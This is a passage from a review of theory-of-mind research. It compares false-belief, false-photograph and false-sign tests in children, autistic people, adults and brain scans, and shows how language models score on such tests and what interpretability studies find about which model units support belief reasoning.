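| GPT-3.5 | 62.9% | 52.5% | 10.4 points |
| Flan-PaLM | 93.6% | 84.3% | 9.3 points |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 88.6% | 5.7 points |
| People | 97.5% | 90.4% | 7.1 points |

The paper came out in January 2026, but Street and colleagues collected the models' answers between February 2023 and January 2024, and all five models are old.

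GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM nearly always got the facts right, as a usable test requires, so factual errors don't explain most of their mistakes about mental states. People also did worse on mental statements than on factual ones, and the difference was slightly larger for them than for GPT-4. A model that does worse on beliefs than on facts therefore doesn't necessarily have more trouble with beliefs than people do.

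The top three rows don't support any conclusion about mental states. LaMDA answered "true" to everything and scored 50% because half of the statements were true. PaLM and GPT-3.5 scored 59.6% and 62.9% on the factual statements, where guessing would score 50%. These scores contradict Street and colleagues' claim, in their discussion, that the two models performed well on the factual statements and poorly on the mental ones. The models' answers also changed easily with the form of the question. PaLM answered "true" 73% of the time when the question offered "true or false" and 47% of the time when it offered "false or true". The two models' low scores on mental states may reflect trouble with the stories or with the answer format.

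The 97.5% in the row for people needs a different caution, because it is the score of a crowd. More than 29,000 people each judged one statement, and Street and colleagues counted a statement as correct if the majority judged it correctly, so individual mistakes cancel out. They chose not to use attention checks, partly because such checks tend to remove more young and less educated participants, but the majority vote limits the damage from careless answers.

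### Arranging the facts and arranging a belief

In all of these tests the respondent reads about events that have already happened. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, instead let the model control the events. The model gets a list of goals and has to achieve them by moving people and objects around a simulated building, without telling anyone anything. To make Sally believe that the marble is in the basket when it is in the box, the model would have to let her see the marble in the basket, send her out of the room and then move the marble to the box.

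Slater and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 600 tasks. Forty people also did a click-and-drag version. Each task combines several goals. Some are about the world, such as "Ava is in the break room". Others are about beliefs, such as "Liam believes Ava is in the break room", or about what one person thinks another believes.

The people and all six models did better with goals about the world than with goals about beliefs, and better at producing true beliefs than false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of succeeding at a false-belief task were about a sixth of the odds for a true-belief task. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to do better than the people, who had to pass two simple false-belief tasks to enter the study.

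This resembles the usual pattern of good scores on reality questions and worse ones on belief questions, but some of the difference comes from planning. Putting Ava in the break room takes one instruction and works whoever is watching, while meeting a goal about what Liam believes depends on who is in which room at each step. A move made for one goal can also undo another. A model could therefore understand what Liam would believe after each event and still fail to find a sequence of events that meets every goal.

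To estimate how much the planning matters, Slater and colleagues turned every task into a reading test. They wrote a story in which the goals were already met and asked one question about each goal. Some questions were factual, such as "Which room is Object 1 in?", and others were about beliefs. On false-belief tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times as high when it only had to answer questions. For GPT-5 they found no significant difference, so its remaining failures probably do not come mainly from planning. But a model passed the reading test only if it answered every question correctly, so the pass rate does not show whether a model that failed was wrong about where the object was or about what the person believed.

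### Facts from training and facts from the story

A reality question can also be about the actual world. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 sentences on subjects such as history, medicine and law. Half are true, and the other half are the same sentences changed slightly to make them false. They used these sentences to build KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions, and tested 15 models on it, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. The figures here are from the 2024 version of the study, and a later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025.

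In KaBLE, the equivalent of a reality question is "Is it true that p?", where p is one of the sentences. The belief questions seem trivial. One is "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", and the answer is always yes. Another is "James believes that p. Does James believe that p?"

The models confirmed the speaker's belief 92.1% of the time when it was true, but only 54.4% of the time when it was false. For example, when a user wrote that they believed cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis and asked whether they believed it, GPT-4o answered that this could not be determined. Yet the models recognised true statements with 85.7% accuracy.

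These results resemble the familiar combination of good factual scores, bad belief scores and a bias towards reality, but the belief question is much less demanding than the one about Sally. Nobody leaves the room and the text states the belief outright, so a wrong answer can't come from misjudging what somebody saw.

Suzgun and colleagues report 80.7% accuracy on third-person beliefs, such as James's. If the conflict between belief and fact were the whole problem, models should score the same on the user's beliefs as on James's. But developers train chatbots to correct users' mistakes, so a model might treat "Do I believe that p?" as an invitation to discuss whether p is true. This explanation is plausible, but the scores do not test it directly. If it is right, the model misreads what the user wants, much like a child who hears "Where will Sally look?" as "Where should she look?"

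As in the wine story, the verb affected the answers. Suzgun and colleagues report that models recognised true statements more accurately when they followed "I know that" (92.1%) than when they stood alone (85.7%). "Know" implies that what follows is true, so a model could answer from the verb alone, without using any knowledge of the subject.

Unlike the question about the marble, KaBLE's factual questions also don't test whether a model understood the text. A model can answer "Where is the marble really?" only from the story, so a correct answer is evidence that it took in the sentence about the move. In KaBLE, the fact about arthritis comes from training, so a model can answer "Is it true that p?" correctly without reading who believes it. KaBLE also has no memory question, because nothing in the text changes.

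Facts from training can also be missing or out of date. Suzgun and colleagues told GPT-4o that they believed, correctly, that Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The prize was too recent to be in the model's training data, and the model failed to confirm the belief. In a story about a marble, the text supplies all the relevant facts, and later news can't change them.

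In practice the two kinds of fact often mix. In the story about David and Marta, the wine goes from the garage to the fridge in all 16 versions. Wine is often kept in a fridge, so a model biased toward "fridge" would answer the reality question correctly even without tracking the move. It would get the memory question wrong, which is a good reason to ask both. The reversed stories in Kosinski's battery guard against this bias more directly, because general knowledge about where things belong helps with one version and hurts with the other.

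## False photographs and false signs as controls in research on people

Someone who answers the reality and memory questions correctly and the belief question wrongly seems to have trouble with beliefs, but the error could also come from another difference between the questions. The belief question asks for a state that is no longer true but that something, in this case a mind, still represents. Neither control does this. The reality question asks how things are now, so the current state doesn't have to be set aside. The memory question asks about an earlier state, but the words "in the beginning" make it clear that this state is over.

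Sally still believes that the marble is in the basket after Anne has moved it. A respondent could get Sally's belief wrong because they have trouble reasoning about minds in particular, or about any outdated representation. To separate these explanations, psychologists needed a story in which the outdated representation is not in anyone's mind.

### A photograph in place of Sally

Zaitchik-Samet's doctoral thesis, *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task* (1989), used an instant photograph. She published the photograph study in 1990 under the name Zaitchik. The next table matches her design to the Sally-Anne story, using the marble in both.

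| Step | Sally-Anne story | False-photograph story |
|---|---|---|
| The first state | Sally sees the marble in the basket | Somebody photographs the marble in the basket |
| The break | Sally leaves the room | The photograph comes out of the camera, and the child sees only its back |
| The change | Anne moves the marble to the box | Anne moves the marble to the box |
| The question | Where does Sally think the marble is? | In the photograph, where is the marble? |
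| Right answer | Basket | Basket |
| Answer with a reality bias | Box | Box |

The photograph must stay hidden, or the child could simply look at it to find the answer. The reality and memory questions have the same answers in both stories. To answer the photograph question, the child must know that a picture shows what was in front of the camera and does not change afterwards, but doesn't need to consider what anyone saw or thinks.

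A respondent who always names the first location will pass the false-photograph test, as in the one-move belief story. Researchers can detect this strategy with a true-photograph version, in which the picture still matches the scene.

### Preschoolers find photographs as hard as beliefs

The children in Zaitchik-Samet's study first took a Polaroid picture and watched it develop, then saw puppet shows. In one, Bert takes Rubber Duckie out of the bathtub, puts it on the bed and photographs it. Ernie then puts the duck back in the bathtub. The experimenter shows the child the back of the photograph and asks, "In the picture, where is Rubber Duckie?"

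The table gives the percentage of right answers, where guessing would score 50%.

| Version | Age | Belief question | Photograph question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 54% | 46% |
| Standard | 4 | 89% | 67% |
| Standard | 5 | Not asked | 82% |
| Reality and memory questions before the photograph question | 4 | 94% | 72% |
| Test question asked before the change and again after it | 3 | 30% | 19% |
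| Test question asked before the change and again after it | 4 | 80% | 55% |

Questions about photographs were no easier than questions about beliefs, and four-year-olds did worse on them. The fourth row also shows how easy the usual control questions are. Of 27 four-year-olds, 26 could say both where the object was now and where it had been when the puppets took the picture, but these 26 then got more than a quarter of the photograph questions wrong.

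Zaitchik-Samet built a tube with a rod across it to check whether the children simply could not keep track of two objects and a machine. The child dropped in one toy and pulled out the rod, so that the toy slid out of sight, then put the rod back and dropped in a second toy, which stayed at the top. Three-year-olds correctly answered 70% of the questions about where the two toys were. The same children were right only 25% of the time when one puppet had replaced another on a mat and they were asked who was on the mat in the picture.

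She concluded that young children have trouble with representations in general. On her account, they assume that beliefs and photographs are accurate and have to unlearn this separately for each. They may unlearn it for beliefs first because they reason about beliefs more often and mistakes about them have worse consequences.

*Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, an unpublished manuscript by Perner, Leekam and colleagues, reports a repeat of the comparison with a doll that changes her dress after somebody has seen or photographed her. The average scores were similar to the earlier ones. Three-year-olds got 34% of the belief questions and 37% of the photograph questions right, and four-year-olds got 76% and 56%. But many children passed only one of the two questions. Of 66 children, 21 passed both, 17 failed both, 16 passed only the belief question and 12 passed only the photograph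 question. The correlation was 0.15, too small to distinguish from zero, so the two questions may depend on different abilities even though they were about equally hard on average.

In a second experiment, Perner and colleagues compared a picture with a mere copy. A doll called Curly has a bicycle printed on his shirt. The experimenter either draws a picture of him wearing it or prints the same bicycle on the shirt of his friend Blondy. Curly then changes the bicycle on his shirt to a butterfly. Of 17 two- and three-year-olds, 94% could say what was on Blondy's shirt, but only 53% could say what was on Curly's shirt in the picture. The question about Blondy is a reality question, because the bicycle is still on his shirt.

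The children who failed often glanced at the back of the picture and then at the real doll. In a third experiment, making the child look at the back of the photograph while answering raised the share of correct answers by about 30 points, to 67%. Making the child look at the character with the false belief barely helped (28% to 33%). Perner and colleagues inferred that the photograph question confuses children about which scene it refers to. "In the picture, who is lying on the mat?" can sound like a question about who is now lying on the mat that the picture shows. They argued that the belief question is hard for a different reason, because the character is wrong about the present.

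The belief and photograph questions also differed in difficulty when their wording was similar. About half the answers were right when the experimenter asked what Mary "thinks" is on Peter's shirt, but only 8% were right when the experimenter followed the wording of the photograph question and asked, "In Mary's head, what is on Peter's shirt?"

### Autistic children do better on photographs

Most of the autistic children in the 1985 Sally-Anne experiment failed the belief question, and researchers could use the photograph story to test whether their difficulty was limited to reasoning about minds. Leekam and Perner (1991), in *Does the autistic-child have a metarepresentational deficit*, photographed a doll in a red dress and then changed the dress to a green one. The autistic children passed this photograph test but failed the false-belief test.

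Leslie and Thaiss (1992) got the same result in *Domain specificity in conceptual development*. In their story, somebody photographs a toy animal on a chair, and the animal then moves to a bed. The autistic children did very poorly on questions about beliefs but scored at or near the maximum on questions about pictures.

Russell, Saltmarsh and Hill (1999), in *What Do Executive Factors Contribute to the Failure on False Belief Tasks*, tested 25 autistic children and 25 children with moderate learning difficulties, matched for vocabulary. Their standard photograph story follows the usual design, with one doll taking another's place after the photograph is taken. The last column is for a harder version they designed, explained below.

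| Children who passed | False belief | Standard photograph | Harder photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic (25) | 10 | 22 | 10 |
| Learning difficulties (25) | 23 | 22 | 18 |

Typical four-year-olds did better on the belief story than on the photograph story, according to a Macmillan textbook figure based on Leslie and Thaiss's data. The photograph story is therefore not simply easier for all children. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It is much stronger evidence than one group failing one test, because no single ranking of the two tests by difficulty fits both groups.

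Charman and Baron-Cohen (1992) found the same pattern with drawings in *Understanding drawings and beliefs*. Autistic participants did as well as typical four-year-olds and participants with learning difficulties on a false-drawing test, but significantly worse on a false-belief test. *Understanding photos, models, and beliefs* (1995) reports that most autistic participants also passed two tests of using a photograph or a scale model as a symbol. Those two tests are less like the Sally-Anne story, because a symbol doesn't have to be false to be used as one.

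Many psychologists inferred from this pattern that the difficulty was specific to reasoning about minds. A stronger claim is that people have a separate mental mechanism for such reasoning, and that autism impairs it. Scholl and Leslie (1999) describe this mechanism as innate, specific to its subject and largely closed off from the rest of thought. Leslie (2000) calls it the theory-of-mind mechanism (ToMM) and links it to autism.

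Leekam and Perner had used their result to argue against an earlier version of Leslie's theory. According to that version, autistic children lack a general ability to keep a representation separate from the facts. The photograph story appears to require this ability as much as the belief story does, so children without it should have failed both.

### A harder photograph story

Russell and colleagues doubted that the photograph story tempts a child toward the wrong answer as strongly as the belief story does. In the Sally-Anne story, the child has to hold back what they know about the marble and keep Sally's situation in mind. Psychologists call these executive demands, and autistic children often struggle with them in tasks that have nothing to do with beliefs. But in the usual photograph story, the child has to name one visible thing instead of another, such as a doll's red dress instead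 of a green one. The doll on the table may not draw the child's answer any more than the doll in the picture does.

Russell and colleagues photographed an empty screen. While the picture developed, they sat a doll in front of the screen, then asked what the photograph would show. The correct answer was "the screen" or "nothing". As the table shows, only 10 of the 25 autistic children passed, the same number as passed the false-belief test.

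Some children failed because they answered a control question wrongly. Nine autistic children and seven of the others said the doll had already been in front of the screen when the experimenter took the photograph. Excluding these children, 10 of 16 autistic children passed, compared with all 18 of the others. The group difference therefore does not depend on children who had lost track of the order of events.

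The equal scores of 10 out of 25 are weaker evidence for a shared cause than they look. Russell and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two tests among the autistic children, so different children were passing each one. They also concede that people rarely photograph an empty backdrop, and a child may find it odd to answer that a picture shows nothing. Still, the two earlier photograph studies had suggested that autistic children have no special trouble with photographs, and in this one a fairly small change to the story made most of the autistic children fail.

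### Outdated photographs and false signs

In 2008 Perner and Leekam objected, in *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false*, that the photograph and belief stories never matched. A photograph of the marble in the basket shows where the marble was when the photograph was taken. It still shows that correctly after the marble is moved, so it is out of date but not false.

Sally's belief is about where the marble is now, so moving the marble makes it false. She would change her mind if somebody told her about the move, but nobody would correct the photograph.

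According to Perner and Leekam, a false sign is the proper match for a false belief. Suppose Sally puts up an arrow pointing to the basket so that visitors can find the marble. Anne then moves the marble to the box and leaves the arrow alone. The arrow is supposed to show where the marble is now, but it points to the wrong place. The test question is where the arrow shows the marble to be.

| | Sally's belief | Photograph | Sign |
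|---|---|---|---|
| The time it is about | Now | When somebody took it | Now |
| After the move | False | Correct but outdated | False |
| Is it mental? | Yes | No | No |

Perner and Leekam report that children's results on false-sign tasks are strongly associated with their results on false-belief tasks, while their results on photograph tasks are not. They also cite a variant of the false-sign task, using a misleading signal, that autistic children found very difficult. If autistic children fail on signs as well as beliefs, their success with photographs does not show that their deficit is limited to reasoning about minds. They could equally succeed because the photograph is only outdated, whereas the sign and the belief are false about the present.

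This considerably weakens the argument from photographs, which depended on the two stories differing only in whether they involved a mind. It does not establish that reasoning about signs and reasoning about beliefs use the same ability, because two tests can correlate for other reasons, such as both depending on language skills. Signs also involve minds to some extent, since somebody puts up an arrow to inform somebody else, and a child may need some grasp of that purpose to see that the arrow is wrong.

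Those who favour a specialised mechanism can accept the sign results. *Evidence for a Weak but Reliable Processing Advantage for False Beliefs* (Samuel, Cole and colleagues, 2023) describes a theory from Cohen, Sasaki and German (2015) in which a mechanism that exists for mental states can also handle similar non-mental ones. On that theory, a child whose mechanism works poorly could fail on both signs and beliefs. A failure on signs therefore doesn't count against the theory, but its supporters need other evidence that beliefs are special.

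A related account, from Leslie, Friedman and German (2004), adds a process for holding back unwanted answers. This is consistent with Russell and colleagues' results, because a child could represent Sally's belief and still fail to choose it. Samuel and colleagues also note that psychologists still dispute whether autistic people have a theory-of-mind deficit, and cite a 2014 study by Iao and Leekam that used a nonverbal false-sign task.

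### Belief stories and photograph stories in the brain scanner

Brain-imaging researchers use the same comparison. The Transmitter's *Cognition and behavior* describes a typical experiment, in which a person in a scanner reads and hears short stories. Half are about somebody who holds a mistaken belief, and half are about a photograph, map or other visual representation that is no longer accurate.

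Researchers then subtract the brain activity during the photograph stories from the activity during the belief stories. Both kinds of story require people to read, remember an earlier state and set aside the present one, so activity from these demands should largely cancel out. The remaining activity should come from thinking about minds. Reality and memory questions could not replace the photograph stories as a control, because they don't involve a conflict between a representation and the facts.

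Saxe and Kanwisher (2003) used this contrast and found more activity for beliefs in a region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, towards the back of the brain. Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2011) found that the difference held across the individual stories instead of depending on a few of them. Researchers have since given stories from this set to language models.

Perner and Leekam's objection applies here too. If the photographs in the stories are outdated but the beliefs are false, subtracting one condition from the other leaves the effect of falsity as well as the effect of thinking about minds. Including maps helps somewhat, since people normally use a map to find out where things are now, but averaging over photographs and maps hides any difference between them. Perner and Leekam cite imaging experiments that added false-sign stories as further support for their view.

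The contrast has also done little to explain autism. *Cognition and behavior* reports that a comparison of 31 autistic adults with 462 other people found no brain signature of "mind blindness". This does not contradict the results with children, because autistic adults generally do well on simple theory-of-mind tests.

### How fast adults answer

Adults rarely get these questions wrong, so psychologists measure how quickly they answer. If people have a specialised mechanism for mental states, they should work out beliefs faster than equivalent information in a photograph or note. Cohen and German (2010) reason that if people do better on one of two tasks with the same structure, the shared features cannot explain the difference.

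Cohen and German, and later Cohen and colleagues, found that adults judged false beliefs faster than false notes, maps and arrows. An arrow pointing the wrong way is false about the present, so Perner and Leekam's objection to photographs does not apply to this result. But in the 2015 study people had to verify sentences such as "she thinks that the purse is in the left drawer" or "the note shows that the purse is in the left drawer". Samuel and colleagues point out that adults have had far more practice with sentences about what people wrongly think.

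Samuel and colleagues used silent cues instead of sentences. Participants watched a video in which a woman puts a gift in one of two drawers, photographs it and leaves. A man then takes the gift out and either puts it back or moves it to the other drawer. Participants press a left or right key to answer a question indicated by an icon. The question is where the woman believes the gift is if the icon is a picture of her, and where the photograph will show the gift if the icon is a camera. The table gives average response times across four experiments with 136 young adults.

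| Question | Gift put back | Gift moved |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the woman believe the gift is? | 936 ms | 1,035 ms |
| Where will the photograph show the gift? | 931 ms | 1,098 ms |

When the man moved the gift, people answered the belief question 63 milliseconds faster on average than the camera question. The effect is small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, and it appeared in only two of the four experiments when each was analysed separately. When he put the gift back, the two questions took almost equally long. This suggests that people did not simply recognise the woman's icon faster than the camera's.

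In an earlier study, Samuel and colleagues showed the same videos while participants also held a number sequence or a pattern in mind. The difference in that study was 171 milliseconds, so part of it may have come from the extra load. They think the 63 milliseconds that remained without the load could reflect either a specialised mechanism or practice, since people think about beliefs every day and seldom about what an old photograph shows. Practice should perhaps have helped with true beliefs too, but people may already have been answering those questions as fast as they could.

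They also argue that the distinction between outdated and false supports their result. A false belief conflicts with what the participant knows, and resolving that conflict should take time. An outdated photograph involves no such conflict, so it should be quicker to judge. Participants were slower with photographs, so if the distinction matters, the true advantage for beliefs is larger than 63 milliseconds. This reply is about adults' speed and does not explain why autistic children would fail on signs but pass on photographs.

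A reviewer of the study pointed out that the woman in the story takes the photograph to send to a friend, and that a picture sent to tell somebody where a gift is might count as false once the gift has moved. Samuel and colleagues answer that the photograph would mislead only somebody who went looking for the gift, which neither the friend nor the woman has any reason to do. But the reviewer's point shows that the kind of object does not determine whether a record is outdated or false, because a photograph kept as a souvenir is about the past but would work much like a sign if it were sent as directions.

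## Language models on photographs, signs and printed records

Photograph stories can help show whether a language model has trouble with beliefs in particular or with outdated information in general, as they can with children. Researchers began giving such stories to chatbots in early 2023, and those chatbots' scores are now out of date. Later researchers used the stories to look for the parts of a model that affect its answers to belief questions.

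### ChatGPT on beliefs and photographs

Brunet-Gouet, Vidal and Roux (2023), in *Can a conversational agent pass theory-of-mind tasks?*, gave ChatGPT a new text version of the false-belief and false-photograph stories. They found no dissociation between the two.

That could mean that ChatGPT passed both kinds of story or that it failed both. It probably did fairly well, because the first version of the study, *Do conversational agents have a theory of mind?* (2023), reports that ChatGPT kept track of the situation at each point and could refer to a character's mistaken expectations. This is weak evidence, because the summaries of both versions give no scores and the finding covers only one chatbot.

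Brunet-Gouet and colleagues published the first version of their paper in February 2023 with false photographs in its title. They dropped the phrase from the title of the June version, although the summary still describes the photograph stories. The only change listed in the accompanying note is a second experiment, in which GPT-4 solved first-order and second-order false-belief tests but failed items that depended on whether an object was visible, much as GPT-3.5 had failed Ullman's stories about transparent containers. The summary gives no photograph result for GPT-4, which may be why the title changed.

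### Sixteen belief stories and sixteen Photo stories

Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey (2023), in *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, gave four OpenAI models 16 stories about what people think or notice and 16 "Photo" stories, which are mostly about pictures and other records. They adapted both sets from stories that Dodell-Feder and colleagues used in a brain-imaging study.

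Every story ends with a yes-or-no question. In one belief story, Sarah puts her shoes under her dress and goes shopping, and her sister later leaves the shoes under the bed. The question is whether Sarah assumes that the shoes are under her dress. In one Photo story, somebody photographs an apple on a tree, and the wind blows the apple down while the film is developing. The question is whether the photograph shows the apple on the tree.

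Each model answered every question 20 times. A group of 125 people also took the test and averaged 87% on the belief stories and 86% on the Photo stories. Since people found the two sets about equally hard, difficulty alone doesn't explain a model's much lower score on the belief stories.

| Model, oldest first | Rank on Photo stories | Belief stories, plain question | Belief stories, with examples and step-by-step reasoning |
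|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 4th | 68% | No improvement |
| text-davinci-003 | 3rd | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2nd | 50% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 1st | 79% | 100% |

Each newer model did better than the one before on the Photo stories, but GPT-3.5-Turbo came second on those and last on the belief stories. This difference isn't clear evidence of a dissociation between records and beliefs, because most of the model's wrong answers were noncommittal, such as a reply that the story didn't give enough information. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey counted these as errors, so its score of 50% doesn't mean that it was choosing between yes and no at random.

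The replies were graded by hand, and a small difference between two replies could change the grade. For example, a reply that it was unclear what Sarah would assume counted as correct if the model explained that her sister might have told her about the shoes, but as wrong if it gave no reason.

The two sets also differ in how much a reader has to infer. The Photo story states that the apple was on the tree when somebody photographed it, while a reader of the other story has to infer what Sarah assumes. To see whether inference alone could cause the drop, Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey wrote eight more stories that require inference but have no question about anyone's beliefs. In one, Sarah closes every window in a storm and goes down to the basement, and a branch then breaks a window upstairs. The question is whether she finds all the windows closed.

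The models ranked in the same order as on the belief stories, with GPT-4 first and GPT-3.5-Turbo last. Eight stories are too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that the weaker models had trouble drawing conclusions of any kind, or were reluctant to state them. The Photo stories could not show this because many of them require little inference.

### Few stories and many repetitions

The 320 answers from asking 16 questions 20 times each are not independent pieces of evidence. Text-davinci-003 got six of the belief stories wrong all 20 times. Its overall score was 63%, so it must have got the other ten right nearly every time. In one of the six, which is almost the same as the Maxi story from 1983, Jenny puts her chocolate in a cupboard and Alan moves it to the fridge while she is outside.

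GPT-4 averaged 16% on four stories and was right almost every time on the other twelve. In one of the four, a cashier mishears Jill and makes her a mocha instead of a latte, and the question is whether Jill thinks her drink will taste like a mocha. Each story is worth about six percentage points, so a slightly different choice of stories could have changed the ranking of the models.

The improvement in the last column of the table came from giving each model two solved examples with the reasoning written out, along with an instruction to think step by step. The examples didn't have to be about beliefs. When Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey used two Photo stories as examples, GPT-4 and text-davinci-003 also improved on the belief stories they had failed.

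This could mean that a model reasons about records and beliefs in a similar way, but a simpler explanation is that any worked example encourages a model to reason through the story before it answers. Examples about a party dress and a mixed-up lunch also helped, although they involve neither an outdated record nor a mistaken belief.

### Which Photo stories are about outdated records

Several of the Photo stories include a picture or recording but end with a question about something else. In one, builders add a storey to a house after somebody has photographed it, and the question is whether the house is currently one storey tall, which is an ordinary reality question. Some of the belief stories also end with a question about something other than a belief. In one, a bear drinks the soda from a cooler, and the question is whether the campers find the cooler empty of soda.

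| What the question is about | Photo stories | Belief stories |
|---|---|---|
| What an outdated record shows | 11 | 0 |
| What somebody wrongly believes | 0 | 10 |
| What is true, or what somebody will see or find | 5 | 5 |
| What somebody knows | 0 | 1 |

All four stories that GPT-4 had difficulty with are among the ten about false beliefs. It averaged about 66% on those ten, well below its overall score of 79%. Text-davinci-003 failed five of the ten, so it scored about 50% on them. The reported scores therefore overstate how well both models handled false beliefs.

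A similar calculation for the 11 outdated records would give a fairer comparison, but it requires the scores for the individual Photo stories. A model with a moderate reality bias could still do well on the whole Photo set, because the current state is the right answer to the five reality questions.

Most of the 11 records, such as a family video, an 1885 painting of a riverbank and a girl's school pictures, are outdated but not false. The clearest exception is a label for a rose bed that dandelions have taken over. A garden label is supposed to show what is growing there now, so this one works like a false sign. An explorer's map of an island and an architect's copy of a floor plan may also work this way, since people use both to find out how things are. At most three stories therefore involve something like a false sign, which is too few to show whether language models, like children, find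 signs harder than photographs.

### Using photograph stories to find parts of a model

In the brain-scanner experiments, researchers subtract the activity during photograph stories from the activity during belief stories. Two teams have tried the same subtraction with language models. A model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Researchers treat each position in the list as a unit, roughly comparable to a small spot in a brain scan.

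The researchers give the model belief stories and photograph stories and record the value of every unit. They run a statistical test on each unit to see how consistently its values differ between the two kinds of story. They then set the units with the largest differences to zero and test the model again. If those units matter for reasoning about beliefs, the model's belief scores should fall further than when the researchers set the same number of other units to zero.

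Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, used ten belief stories and ten photograph stories from the same brain-imaging set. They studied 11 language models and five models that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They removed 1% of the units from the language models, then tested those models on false-belief questions from ToMi, FANToM and a third collection, OpenToM.

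Removing the units that responded most to belief stories lowered belief scores no more than removing random units did. Jamaa and colleagues also selected units by comparing hard sums with easy ones. In all three collections, removing these arithmetic units lowered belief scores more than removing the belief units did. The photograph contrast evidently had not identified units that matter more than others for answering belief questions.

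One likely reason is the small number of stories. Taking the top 1% always yields a set of units, even if none responds specifically to beliefs. With ten stories on each side, many units will score highly by chance. The arithmetic comparison had 100 problems on each side, so its ranking was probably more reliable.

Jamaa and colleagues also compared the top units with those at the bottom of the ranking, which they describe as the least involved. That description is doubtful, because a unit gets a negative score if it responds more strongly to photograph stories than to belief stories, and the lowest-ranked units are those with the largest difference in that direction. Removing them might well do harm. This doesn't affect the comparison with random units, which is more informative.

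### The outdated bus schedule

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used far more stories. They gave GPT-5 a few examples from earlier brain-imaging studies and had it write 100 new stories of each type. They wanted to know whether models use the same units for reasoning about minds and for pragmatic understanding, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

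In one control story, a transit agency prints a bus schedule and then changes Route 9 to depart an hour later, while the old paper copies stay in circulation. The model must say whether Route 9 departs earlier or later on the printed schedule. The right answer is "earlier", and "later" would suggest a reality bias. Tsvilodub and colleagues group this story with false photographs, but passengers read a schedule to find out when the bus leaves now, so a schedule matches a false belief better than a photograph does.

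They ran the procedure on 20 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families, using four sets of stories. The set with the bus schedule compares stories about beliefs and desires with stories about outdated records and plain descriptions. For comparison, they also removed units whose values hardly differed between the belief stories and the controls. Choosing units this way avoids the problem with the bottom of the ranking.

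Across all models and selection methods, removing the located units lowered performance on theory-of-mind tests by 0.25 on the statistical model's scale, 0.06 more than removing the comparison units did. If the scale is log-odds, as is usual for this kind of model, a language model with 70% accuracy would fall to about 65% without the located units and about 66% without the comparison units. The extra effect is statistically credible but very small, and most of the drop comes from removing any units at all.

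Removing the located units also lowered scores on pragmatic tests, slightly more than removing the comparison units did. Tsvilodub and colleagues see this as suggestive evidence that models use some of the same mechanisms for both kinds of test. But they could not show that removing the units lowered scores more on pragmatic tests than on general language tests.

Only two of the four sets of stories yielded units whose removal did clearly more harm than removing the comparison units. One was the set with the outdated records, and the other was about economic games and used a different kind of control. In one of the economic stories, Ben turns down an insultingly low offer without knowing that a computer error caused it. The belief question is why he thinks the offer was low, and the control is a reality question about the same story, namely how much money he will have. An outdated record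 and a reality question both worked as controls for locating units in this study, although neither produced a large effect.

The located units may not be specific to beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave some of the models a task that required tracking objects and their states, with no questions about minds. Removing the units hurt performance on this task about as much as on the theory-of-mind tests.

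Subtracting the photograph stories should remove the tracking of earlier and later states. If the units located this way still matter for tracking objects, the subtraction probably did not remove all of that tracking. Belief questions may require more of it, since the reader has to follow both the object and the people. Whatever the reason, a model seems to answer belief questions partly with the same mechanisms it uses for reality and memory questions.

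### A slot for the colour and a switch for the question

Steele and colleagues, whose painted-cup tests were described earlier, copied a small part of a model's activity from one text to another and observed how the answer changed. This method is more precise than removing 1% of the model's units.

In the main test, the model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and then has to complete one of three sentences. The right answer is blue for "Anna thinks the cup is" and red for "In fact the cup is". The third sentence, "The cup is", doesn't specify belief or reality, and the models usually complete it with the real colour.

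Steele and colleagues propose that two parts of the model's activity produce these answers. The value slot holds a colour that the text gives to the cup. The router, which acts at the end of the question, determines whether the model answers with the believed colour or the real one. Both are patterns spread over many units, not separate components that a programmer built in.

They search for such a pattern automatically, without changing the model. The search selects the small part of the model's activity that most reliably changes the answer when copied from one text to another.

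In the simplest experiment, Anna believes that the cup is blue in one text and red in another. With the first text, the model answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks. The researchers then copy the pattern they located from the model's processing of the second text into its processing of the first, and change nothing else. The model now answers "red", so the copied pattern controls which colour the model gives.

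They then took a pattern they had located with belief questions and copied it in while the model was answering a reality question. The pattern was nearly as effective there as on belief questions, whereas it should not have changed the answer if the slot held only beliefs. Steele and colleagues summarise the transfer as 89–95%, but one of their three main models, OLMo-2, reached only 85% in one direction. The pattern also worked with materials instead of colours.

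This means that the slot, the pattern that controls the answer, does not distinguish belief from reality. The model still encodes the difference at that point, because a simple classifier trained on the activity at the colour words identified with perfect accuracy whether a colour came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the sentence about reality. But changing the slot didn't change which of the two colours the model selected.

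### Switching from reality to belief

To find the router, Steele and colleagues used a second text about a different object in a different colour. Suppose this text is about somebody who believes that a bowl is green. The model would normally complete "The cup is" with "red". Before it does, the researchers copy a pattern from the text about the bowl into the last word, "is". The next table shows how the answer would depend on what the pattern carries.

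| What the copied pattern carries | Answer about the cup |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Red, the real colour |
| The colour of the bowl | Green |
| A switch from reality to belief | Blue, the colour Anna believes it is |

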